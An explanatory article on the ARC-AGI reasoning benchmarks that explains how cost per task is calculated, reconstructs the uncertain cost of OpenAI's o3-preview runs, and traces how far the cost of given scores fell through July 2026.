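# The falling cost per task on ARC-AGI and other hard reasoning benchmarks

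## What is ARC-AGI, and what does cost per task measure?

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, made up of visual puzzles that people can solve without training or special knowledge. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the series, runs competitions on it and tests commercial models.

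*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 20% to about 34%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%, at a cost that later estimates put in the thousands of dollars per puzzle. By the end of July 2026, a Chinese model with freely downloadable parameters scored 89% for two cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). Cheaper hardware, lower prices and models that need less computation could each account for some of that fall. The cost per puzzle doesn't separate these causes, so it helps to know how ARC Prize calculates it.

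### The puzzles

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. The same unstated rule turns the input into the output in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration 1     Demonstration 2     Test

0 0 0    0 0 0      0 6 0    6 6 6      4 0 0
0 0 3 -> 3 3 3      0 0 0 -> 0 0 0      0 0 0 -> ?
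0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 8
```

In both demonstrations, one coloured cell spreads across its row. The test grid has two coloured cells, so the solver must extend the rule slightly beyond the examples. The top row becomes 4 4 4, the bottom row becomes 8 8 8, and the middle row stays empty. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and each task has its own rule. Solvers get two attempts because some tasks are ambiguous, as ARC Prize (2025) explained when it launched the second version.

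Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, might reward computing power, which costs money, more than reasoning. Entrants in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, in which software tries many candidate rules until one fits. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but drops the tasks that brute force had solved and uses rules that interact. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape.

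People take longer to solve tasks from version 2 than from version 1. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for a version 1 task and 300 seconds for a version 2 task, a tenfold difference. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes for version 2, which would make the difference about fivefold.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize takes the median first-time human player as the baseline for each level and scores a completed level as

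level score = min( (human actions ÷ AI actions)², 1.15 )

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 25% for the level. Later levels count more toward the game's average. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score. The version 3 score therefore reflects how efficiently a model uses actions, but not how much money or computation it uses.

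The best models now score close to the maximum on all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%. Nine other model releases also score 98.5% on version 1, where the leaders now differ mostly in cost.

### The test sets

| Version | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
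| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

The counts for the games come from *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays them. Anyone can download the public tasks, and developers can train on them. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private set off the internet and uses it to verify the scores of commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree to retain no data, but ARC Prize concedes that some leakage is possible over time. It shares the private set with only a few trusted parties and uses it to decide the competition, whose entries run without internet access on the contest platform Kaggle.

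Scores from different sets are hard to compare. On version 1, the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones. For version 2, the foundation balanced the sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. Its statements about version 3 conflict. The testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, while ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had described them as easier by design. A cheap score on public tasks is therefore weak evidence about the semi-private ones, especially for a model that may have trained on the public set.

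### From tokens to dollars

Companies sell access to their models by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes, and they charge different rates for input and output. Cost per task is the average bill:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose a model writes 20,000 output tokens on a puzzle and the provider charges $10 per million. The output costs 20,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20. If the puzzle takes up 5,000 input tokens at $2 per million, the input adds $0.01. Most of the output is reasoning that the model writes before the answer grid.

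ARC Prize calculates cost from a single run at public retail rates. On versions 1 and 2, the model works without code execution or web search. The foundation's policy caps the cost of a run on the semi-private set at $10,000, or $100 per task on version 1 and about $83 on version 2. Its version 3 tests of GPT-6 Astra exceeded the cap, costing $17,000 to $50,000 a run.

### Reasoning effort and the scaling curve

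Most current models have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max, that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Thinking time can greatly affect the cost of a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a version 1 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built for longer reasoning, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. At the $10 rate above, those tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent for Gemini 3 Pro and $1.38 for Deep Think.

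ARC Prize often tests one model at several effort levels, so a single model can appear on the leaderboard as a series of connected points. The line through them, called an inference scaling curve, shows how the score rises as the model uses more computation per task. ARC Prize's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1 are an example.

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
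|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | $0.07 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | $0.26 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | $2.58 |

Researchers often describe such curves as log-linear, meaning that every doubling of spending adds about the same number of points, but this one flattens quickly. The score rises by about eight points per doubling of cost from low to medium, and by less than half a point per doubling from high to max. The last two gains may be sampling noise, because half a point is half of one task in a set of 100, and the sampling error on a score near 90% from a single run is about three percentage points.

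Where a curve flattens depends on how hard the test is for the model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on version 1 at both high and max effort, while on version 2 the score rose from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at max. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained five points on version 1 and fifteen on version 2 between low and max effort.

A model can cost less to run at a higher reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% for $23,457 with reasoning switched off and 98.6% for $17,332 at max effort, both with software that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. A likely explanation is that a model that plans well makes fewer moves, and every move in a game uses more tokens. The usual pattern, in which higher scores cost more, fits the static puzzles better than the games.

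### The cost-score frontier

A score is hard to interpret without a cost, because extra computation can improve accuracy. ARC Prize has reported both since March 2025, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots one against the other. The cost-score frontier is the set of systems on such a chart that no other system beats on both cost and score.

ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives examples from June 2025. OpenAI's o3 at high effort was on the frontier, scoring 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.50 a task. The supposedly stronger o3-pro was not, because it scored 59.3% and cost $4.16 a task. The smaller o4-mini was also on the frontier because it cost less than o3, at $0.41 a task, and scored only slightly lower, at 58.7%.

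The chart lets readers compare the costs of models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 33%, but Flash cost 3.7 cents per task and Pro cost 57 cents, about 15 times as much. It also shows how scores differ at a similar cost. At roughly 40 cents per task, o4-mini scored 58.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40%.

The matched-score comparison works better for tracking prices over time. It gives a ratio of dollar costs, which keeps its meaning from year to year, whereas the room for gains in points shrinks as scores near 100%. But it is less reliable on the flat part of a curve, where score rises little as cost increases. Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than twice as much at 92.5% as at 92.0%, so a match made there could be off by a factor of two through luck alone. An error of that size would matter little for a ratio in the thousands, but it might undermine a ratio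 of two or three.

### What a person costs

ARC Prize also reports a cost per task for human solvers. For ARC-AGI-2 the figure is $17, based on what the foundation spent, though it believes the true limit is more like $2 to $5. It paid participants $115 to $150 to attend a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. It set the attendance fee high to encourage people to come, but only 70% of those who registered did.

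Both figures are consistent with the published counts. Chollet and colleagues recorded 515 individual sessions and 8,277 solved test grids, which at those rates of pay comes to $12 to $14 per solved grid. About a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, so the cost per solved task would be somewhat higher, at about $17. The lower estimate fits the time people took. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes, which costs $3 to $4 at the session fee. At an ordinary wage of $20 an hour it would cost under 80 cents, so even the $2 to $5 range is based on generous pay.

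It is less clear what score the $17 buys. The leaderboard's "human panel" scores 100% on version 2 because at least two of the people who tried each task solved it. Between two and ten people tried each one. The average participant scored 60% in the launch figures. A post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*, calls the panel score misleading and argues that the technical paper implies a human score of about 48%. A fair comparison would set the $17 against the cost of a model that scores around 50% or 60%. Getting near 100% from people would require paying several of them for each task.

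A wage is also a poor measure of the energy a person uses to produce an answer. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy a participant's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents, so nearly all the pay is for the person's time.

### Why a list price is not a measure of computation

Much the same is true of models. A token price reflects the provider's hardware and electricity costs, its margin, and what it thinks customers will pay. The provider can change the price overnight without changing the model. The work behind each token also varies, since a large model generally does more arithmetic per token than a small one. The leaderboard's notes mark some costs as estimates based on the prices of two other models, o1-pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

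DeepSeek V4 Flash shows how poorly a task's cost can indicate the number of tokens used. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gives the model's price as $0.27 per million output tokens. At that rate, the 20,000 tokens that cost 20 cents in the example above would cost about half a cent. The model's two cents per puzzle would pay for something like 70,000 output tokens, so it is cheap but probably does not reason briefly.

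Cost per task can also rise while token use falls. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index of model ability, found that GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it used fewer tokens, because OpenAI charged more per token. Neither the cost nor the token count shows whether computation per task rose or fell, because OpenAI does not publish how much computation each token requires.

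## What did the o3 preview runs cost, and how certain is the figure?

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to present test results for its new reasoning model, o3, during its "12 Days of OpenAI" announcements. The foundation had tested o3-preview on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model scored 76% with a limit on computation and 88% without it. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had scored about 31%.

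OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so every published cost is an estimate that multiplies the tokens the model used by another model's price. As the assumed price changed, the estimate for the 88% run rose from about $3,000 per task to about $30,000 and then fell to about $4,500, though the token count stayed the same.

### Six attempts or 1,024

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the token counts. In the low-compute run, the model made 6 attempts, or samples, at each task and used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks. In the high-compute run, it made 1,024 attempts at each task and used 5.7 billion tokens. ARC's rules allow two answers per task, so the system still had to narrow its samples down to two answers at most.

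Dividing the totals shows how the two runs differed:

```
Low:      33,500,000 tokens ÷ 100 tasks ÷     6 samples = about 56,000 per sample
High:  5,700,000,000 tokens ÷ 100 tasks ÷ 1,024 samples = about 56,000 per sample
```

The average attempt was equally long in both runs, but the high-compute run contained about 170 times as many attempts, close to the ratio of 172 that the foundation gives. Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford University who writes about AI progress, calculated that each attempt filled about 137 pages and that the high-compute run's attempts at a single puzzle came to 43 million words, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

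The extra attempts raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. They used about 170 times as much computation, which is a little over seven doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average.

ARC tasks suit repeated sampling because a solver can test a proposed rule on the demonstration pairs before submitting an answer, as Pfister and Jud (2025) point out in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. This makes brute-force search possible, and they argue that o3 got its high score that way. The 1,024 samples are consistent with their account, but the token counts don't show how the system chose among them.

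### Three prices for the same tokens

Pfister and Jud cite the foundation's original estimate of about $346,000 for the whole high-compute run, or $3,460 per task. News reports rounded the per-task figure to $3,400 or $3,000. Dividing the total by 172 gives $2,012 for the low-compute run, or $20 per task. The low-compute run used 335,000 tokens per task, so $20 per task is $60 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charged for o1 output.

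In March 2025, OpenAI began selling developers access to o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) reported that it charged $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1. Soon afterwards the foundation recalculated the o3-preview costs at the o1-pro price. Mike Knoop of the foundation told TechCrunch that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computation both models used when answering. He called the price a proxy, to be replaced once OpenAI announced the actual price.

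The new price raised the low-compute estimate from $20 to $200 per task. Multiplying $200 by 172 gives $34,400 per task for the high-compute run. TechCrunch's article, which BusinessGhana reposted, put the cost at "possibly around $30,000", and Ord wrote that it had "presumably" risen to $30,000. Both figures look like the old $3,000 multiplied by ten.

By December 2025 a third estimate was in use. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news item from that month, gives about $4,500 per task for the 88% score. Vahdati and colleagues give $4,560, and $26 for the low-compute run. The estimates for the two runs are again consistent, since $4,500 ÷ 172 is about $26. At 57 million tokens per task, $4,560 is exactly $80 per million. That was the output price of o3-pro, which OpenAI had launched in June 2025 at a much lower price than o1-pro, according to *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*. The foundation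 probably replaced o1-pro's price with o3-pro's in its estimate.

| When | Price borrowed from | Per million output tokens | Low-compute run, per task | High-compute run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| Spring 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,400 |
| By December 2025 | o3-pro (inferred) | $80 | $26 | $4,500 |

These sums treat every token as output. Input tokens are cheaper, but a puzzle is short compared with 56,000 tokens of reasoning, so the error should be small.

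Chollet and colleagues give a fourth figure of $20,000 per task for the high-compute run, alongside $200 for the low-compute run. Those costs differ by a factor of 100, which doesn't match the 172-fold difference in computation. The $20,000 may have been meant only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still appears in the January 2026 version of their paper, although the lower estimate was already in use.

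The repricing also removed the 88% result from the foundation's public chart. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quotes a note explaining that the chart included only systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". Ord took this to mean $10,000 per task. The chart supports his reading because it still included the low-compute run, which would have cost $20,000 in total at $200 per task.

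### Which price comes closest?

Knoop had some reason to choose o1-pro, since it and the o3 preview both spent a lot of computation on each answer. But using a "pro" price may count the same work twice. According to OpenAI's developer page *o1-pro*, that model uses more compute "to think harder". OpenAI charged ten times as much per token for o1-pro as for o1, and from June 2025 ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3.

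ARC Prize's June figures were $4.16 per task for o3-pro and $0.50 for o3 at high effort. At $80 and $8 per million output tokens, those amounts would buy about 52,000 and 62,000 tokens. If ARC Prize used those prices, the two models produced similar numbers of billable tokens, and o3-pro cost more per token. The higher price presumably covers extra work that the token count leaves out, such as parallel attempts. The count for o3-preview, however, already includes all 1,024 attempts. Multiplying that count by a "pro" price would then overstate the cost, perhaps by a lot.

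Using the price of the released o3 avoids this problem but could make the estimate too low. OpenAI told the foundation that the released o3 was a smaller model than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI first sold o3 for $40 per million output tokens, then cut the price to $8 in June 2025 "for the very same model", as Willison (2025) noted. The high-compute run would have cost $2,280 per task at the first price and $456 at the second.

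The same 57 million tokens cost from about $460 to $34,000, depending on the price per token. A few thousand dollars per task is the most reasonable guess, though a cost in the hundreds is possible. The $30,000 figure has the weakest support because it relies on a price that OpenAI soon undercut with a newer model. None of these figures is what OpenAI spent on hardware and electricity, which it has not disclosed.

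The choice of price matters because claims about falling costs usually start from the preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 Pro beat the preview's score while cutting the cost "by roughly 390×". GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per task, so the claim assumes the $4,500 estimate. The reduction would be about 300-fold with the December 2024 estimate and almost 3,000-fold with the o1-pro price.

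### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the o3 model it released in April 2025 was not the one tested in December. The released model accepts images as well as text, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and said that this model did not offer as much computation per answer as the preview had used.

The two models also differed in their training data. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said the preview's training data included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Ord describes the same material as 75% of the "public test set". The difference matters because ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public tasks for training and another 400 for evaluation, and training on the evaluation tasks is harder to defend. Neither description implies that the model had seen the semi-private tasks on which ARC Prize scored it. OpenAI said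 it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC data, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public tasks are widely available online.

The foundation tested the new o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 53% | $2.52 | 2.9% |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | $0.23 | 2.3% |
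| o3, low | 41% | $1.22 | 1.9% |
| o4-mini, low | 21% | $0.05 | 1.6% |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the foundation counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, o3 would have reached only 60%, well below the preview's 76%.

At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, while o4-mini answered 29 and got 89% right. The answered tasks were unusually easy, so these percentages shouldn't be compared directly with the preview's similar scores. Answers that came back first were more often correct, and the tasks with no answer tended to be ones that models using less computation also failed. If the missing answers counted as wrong, o3's score would be about 30%. The foundation left these runs off the leaderboard and predicted that fuller testing would lower the scores. o3's score did fall, to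 60.8%, in the complete high-effort result that ARC Prize had published by June.

Longer reasoning was also often unnecessary. When o3 solved a task at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

Knoop had been waiting for an official price, but the one OpenAI announced was for the released o3, a different model that was weaker on these puzzles. That price could not establish what the preview had cost.

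### How large was the step from o1?

The cost estimate also affects how much of an advance o3-preview seems to be. Ord first examined this in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, a January 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. The ARC Prize Foundation's chart plotted scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. The o3 points were much higher than the o1 points, but also much further to the right. Ord estimated that the preview's low-compute run used more than ten times as much computation as o1 at its low setting, and the high-compute run more than a thousand times as much. No o1 result had a similar cost to either o3 result, so the chart could not be used to compare the two models at equal cost.

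A rising line on such a chart is also weak evidence of better reasoning. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on the same problems and took the best answer. Their results also rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, at least between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this brute force, but thought the published data could hardly show it. He still concluded in January that the o3 points seemed to follow a better trend than o1's.

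He also estimated how long the preview's score would take to become affordable. He assumed that better algorithms would cut the necessary computation threefold each year and that cheaper hardware would contribute another factor of 1.4, so costs would fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would take about five years to fall from $3,000 to the $3 he thought an untrained person would charge. His best guess was that AI would pass 88% at human cost in less than six years. The two-cent result of July 2026 reached that milestone in about eighteen months.

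When the foundation switched to the o1-pro price, Ord lowered his assessment of the preview. The low-compute result moved from $20 to $200 on the chart, while the o1 results stayed where they were because OpenAI sold that model at a known price. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that scores on the benchmark rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, the new price would cut the preview's advantage over o1 by about 15 points.

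Ord wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend" on the revised chart. He thought training on ARC tasks could easily explain the small remaining lead. OpenAI had not published an ablation comparing o3 with a version trained without the ARC data, which would show how much this training had helped.

Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in the meantime. Chollet and colleagues list it at 34.5% at high effort, slightly above o1, and Ord estimated that it used a thousandth of o3's computation. He thought it had "really" broken the trend because it matched o1's score at a far lower cost. The pattern continued with o4-mini, which The Decoder reports scored 21% for about five cents per task, compared with about eleven dollars for a similar score from o1-pro.

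Ord's conclusion about o3-mini is more secure than his revised view of the o3 preview. OpenAI sold o3-mini, so it had its own price, whereas his revised view of the preview relied on another model's price. The later estimate of $26 for the preview's low-compute run puts that result almost back where it was in January. At that cost, the preview again looks clearly better than o1 for the money, though its training on ARC tasks may account for part of the lead.

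The released o3 allows a firmer comparison because anyone could check its price and score. Ord calculated that o3 at medium effort scored 22 points higher than o1, about half the preview's 45-point gain in its low-compute run. He was impressed by how much less the released model cost, even compared with OpenAI's own estimate for the preview.

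## How far has the cost of a given ARC score fallen?

The cost of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from roughly $4,500 per task in December 2024 to two cents at the end of July 2026, or about 225,000-fold in 19 months. The cost of scoring about 75% fell closer to 1,300-fold over the same period. Both ratios start from the o3 preview, which never had its own price, so comparing systems that companies sold is a useful check.

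### ARC-AGI-1 at about 88%

The comparison starts on December 20, 2024, when Chollet announced the preview's scores in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. The table lists successively cheaper systems that matched or beat the high-compute run's score of 87.5%.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | about $4,500 | |
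| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | about $44 | 100-fold |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 4-fold |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 6-fold |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | 3-fold |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | 89.0% | $0.02 | 34-fold |

Vahdati and colleagues report the costs of GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6, and ARC Prize reports the cost of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The Deep Think figure of $44.26 is weaker because it is an assumption from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which says the cost is unknown.

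The overall fall and its annual rate follow from the first and last rows:

```
$4,500 ÷ $0.02                          = 225,000
20 December 2024 to 31 July 2026        = 588 days, or 1.61 years
225,000 to the power of (1 ÷ 1.61)      = about 2,100 per year
```

At that rate, the cost halved about every 33 days.

ARC Prize rounds costs to the nearest cent, so the reported two cents could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, and the fall could be 180,000-fold to 300,000-fold. Token prices don't narrow the range much. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* gives a price of $0.28 per million output tokens, so 1.5 to 2.5 cents would buy 54,000 to 89,000 tokens. Either number is plausible for a model that generated more than three times as many tokens as the median model on the company's index.

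The starting cost is much less certain. Estimates based on different OpenAI o-series prices range from about $460 to $34,000 per task, which implies a fall of between 23,000-fold and 1.7 million-fold.

Sampling error adds a little more uncertainty. The preview gained about five points for each tenfold increase in cost, so a three-point error in a score corresponds to about a fourfold difference in the preview's cost. Even if all these errors exaggerated the fall, it would still be about 5,000-fold.

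### ARC-AGI-1 at about 75%

The low-compute run gives a second starting point, at about $26 per task.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | about $26 |
| By November 2025 | Pang's program-search system | 77.1% | $3.97 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, high effort | 72.8% | $0.67 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
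| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, low effort | 84.0% | $0.02 or less |

ARC Prize gives DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost only at max effort, and low effort presumably costs less. If the final cost is taken as two cents, the cost per task fell 1,300-fold from $26. That is about 86-fold per year, or a halving roughly every eight weeks. This probably understates the fall, because DeepSeek's model scored at least eight points higher than the preview. The estimate also depends on the price assumed for the preview. At the lowest o-series price, the preview run would have cost $2.68 per task and the fall would be about 130-fold, while at the highest it would be 10,000-fold.

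For most of 2025, no model on sale scored 75%, so that score had no market price. When ARC Prize compared the major reasoning models in June 2025, the best one on sale was o3 at high effort, which scored 60.8% at 50 cents per task. GPT-5 later scored 65.7% at 51 cents, according to The Decoder, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at 49 cents in November. Over those months, the cost of a top score stayed at about 50 cents per task, while the score rose by about 14 points. Comparing costs only at 75% doesn't show this progress until November, and then shows all of it as a fall in cost.

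By then, models cost about as much as people. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person costs 30 to 60 cents per task, based on one or two minutes of work at median wages. They also cite a study in which the average worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks. Those tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, so the match with Gemini 3 Pro is approximate. The survey concludes that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for similar performance, but it also reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% at 17 cents per task, which is below the human cost range. On these estimates, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 15 to 30 times less than a person.

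### Why the fall is larger at higher scores

The o3 model that OpenAI sold is a third starting point, this one with an actual price. All three comparisons below end with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 89% at two cents per task.

| Starting point | Score | Cost per task | Fall to $0.02 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort, June 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 | 25-fold | about 17-fold |
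| o3-preview, low compute, December 2024 | 75.7% | about $26 | 1,300-fold | about 86-fold |
| o3-preview, high compute, December 2024 | 87.5% | about $4,500 | 225,000-fold | about 2,100-fold |

The ratios are large mostly because high scores used to be so expensive. Raising the preview's score by its last 12 points multiplied its cost by 172. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 84% at low effort to 89% at max effort and still cost no more than about two cents. The ratio between old and new costs therefore grows with the target score, so no single number describes the fall for the whole benchmark.

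The 25-fold figure is the safest and most conservative of the three, because DeepSeek's model scored 28 points higher than o3. The cost also fell between DeepSeek's own models. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed the updated DeepSeek R1 at 21.2% for 4.6 cents. About a year later, V4 Flash scored four times as high for less than half the cost.

### The 390-fold and 300-fold claims

Two widely repeated claims describe how far the cost fell in the first year. One is OpenAI's 390-fold figure for GPT-5.2 Pro. The other is about GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Aigazine reported that it scored 72.8% at $0.674 per task, about 300 times less than the $200 then listed for the preview's low-compute run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts" and said he had "consistently underestimated" how fast such costs fall.

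The two numbers are based on different prices for the same model's tokens, so they support each other less than they seem to. OpenAI's comparison uses $80 per million tokens and the GPT-5.1 comparison uses $600. The table shows both claims recalculated at each price.

| Price assumed for o3-preview, per million tokens | High-compute run to GPT-5.2 Pro | Low-compute run to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (o1-pro) | 2,960-fold | 300-fold |
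| $80 (o3-pro) | 390-fold | 39-fold |
| $60 (o1) | 300-fold | 30-fold |
| $8 (released o3, after its price cut) | 39-fold | 4-fold |

Whichever price is used, the fall in cost at a score of 88% is about ten times the fall at 75%. The 390-fold claim is reasonable if the preview would have cost about $4,500. On the same assumption, the 300-fold claim shrinks to 39-fold. The last row is probably too low, because the released o3 was a smaller model than the preview.

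Both claims compare slightly different scores. GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points higher than the preview, so 390-fold may understate the fall in cost. If the preview had continued to gain five points per tenfold increase in cost, it would have needed about $17,000 per task to reach 90.5%. GPT-5.1 scored about three points lower than the run it was compared with, which exaggerates its cost advantage. Both differences are within sampling error on a set of 100 tasks.

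Gemini 3 Pro is a closer match for the low-compute run because it scored 75%, less than a point below the preview. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* compares Gemini 3 Pro's cost of $0.493 with $200, a ratio of about 400. With the $26 estimate, the ratio is about 53.

Vahdati and colleagues accept the 390-fold figure but doubt that it shows more efficient reasoning. They think it largely reflects fewer parallel samples. Extra samples may well account for much of the preview's cost, but they can explain only part of the drop, because GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than the preview's six-attempt run and cost less than half as much. Needing fewer attempts to reach the same score is also an improvement in the model, whatever its cause.

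### ARC-AGI-2 at about 55%

Costs are easier to compare on ARC-AGI-2, because every system in the table below runs on models with published prices. AI systems scored near zero on the benchmark when it appeared. In June 2025, the best score in ARC Prize's comparison was 8.6%, which Claude Opus 4 reached at $1.93 per task. Six months later, two systems scored above 54%.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
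|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, high effort | 56.0% | $0.04 or less |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The startup Poetiq built software that makes a model check and revise its answers. ARC Prize (2025) found that the software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. It worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per task by Poetiq's account. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached the same level without the software, at half the cost of the Gemini version.

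The cost fell from $15.72 with GPT-5.2 Pro to $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, or about 390-fold, in less than eight months. Measured from Poetiq's system, it fell about 760-fold. Because ARC Prize rounds to the nearest cent, the first ratio could be anywhere from 350 to 450 and the second from 680 to 870. These costs halved about every four weeks. That pace can't reliably be extended to a full year, which would give a fall of more than 10,000-fold, because the data cover only about eight months and end with one unusually cheap model.

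Scores in this range are noisy. On 120 tasks, a score near 55% has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 54% and 56% means little. In ARC Prize's task-by-task results on the public set, DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved several puzzles at low effort that it failed at max effort. The scores still match closely enough to support a cost ratio in the hundreds.

The choice of starting system matters more. Each of the following systems was available by February 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Flash later beat its score for four cents or less:

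| Starting system | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Fall to $0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.6% | $0.23 | 6-fold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | 20-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 55-fold |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | 390-fold |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | 760-fold |

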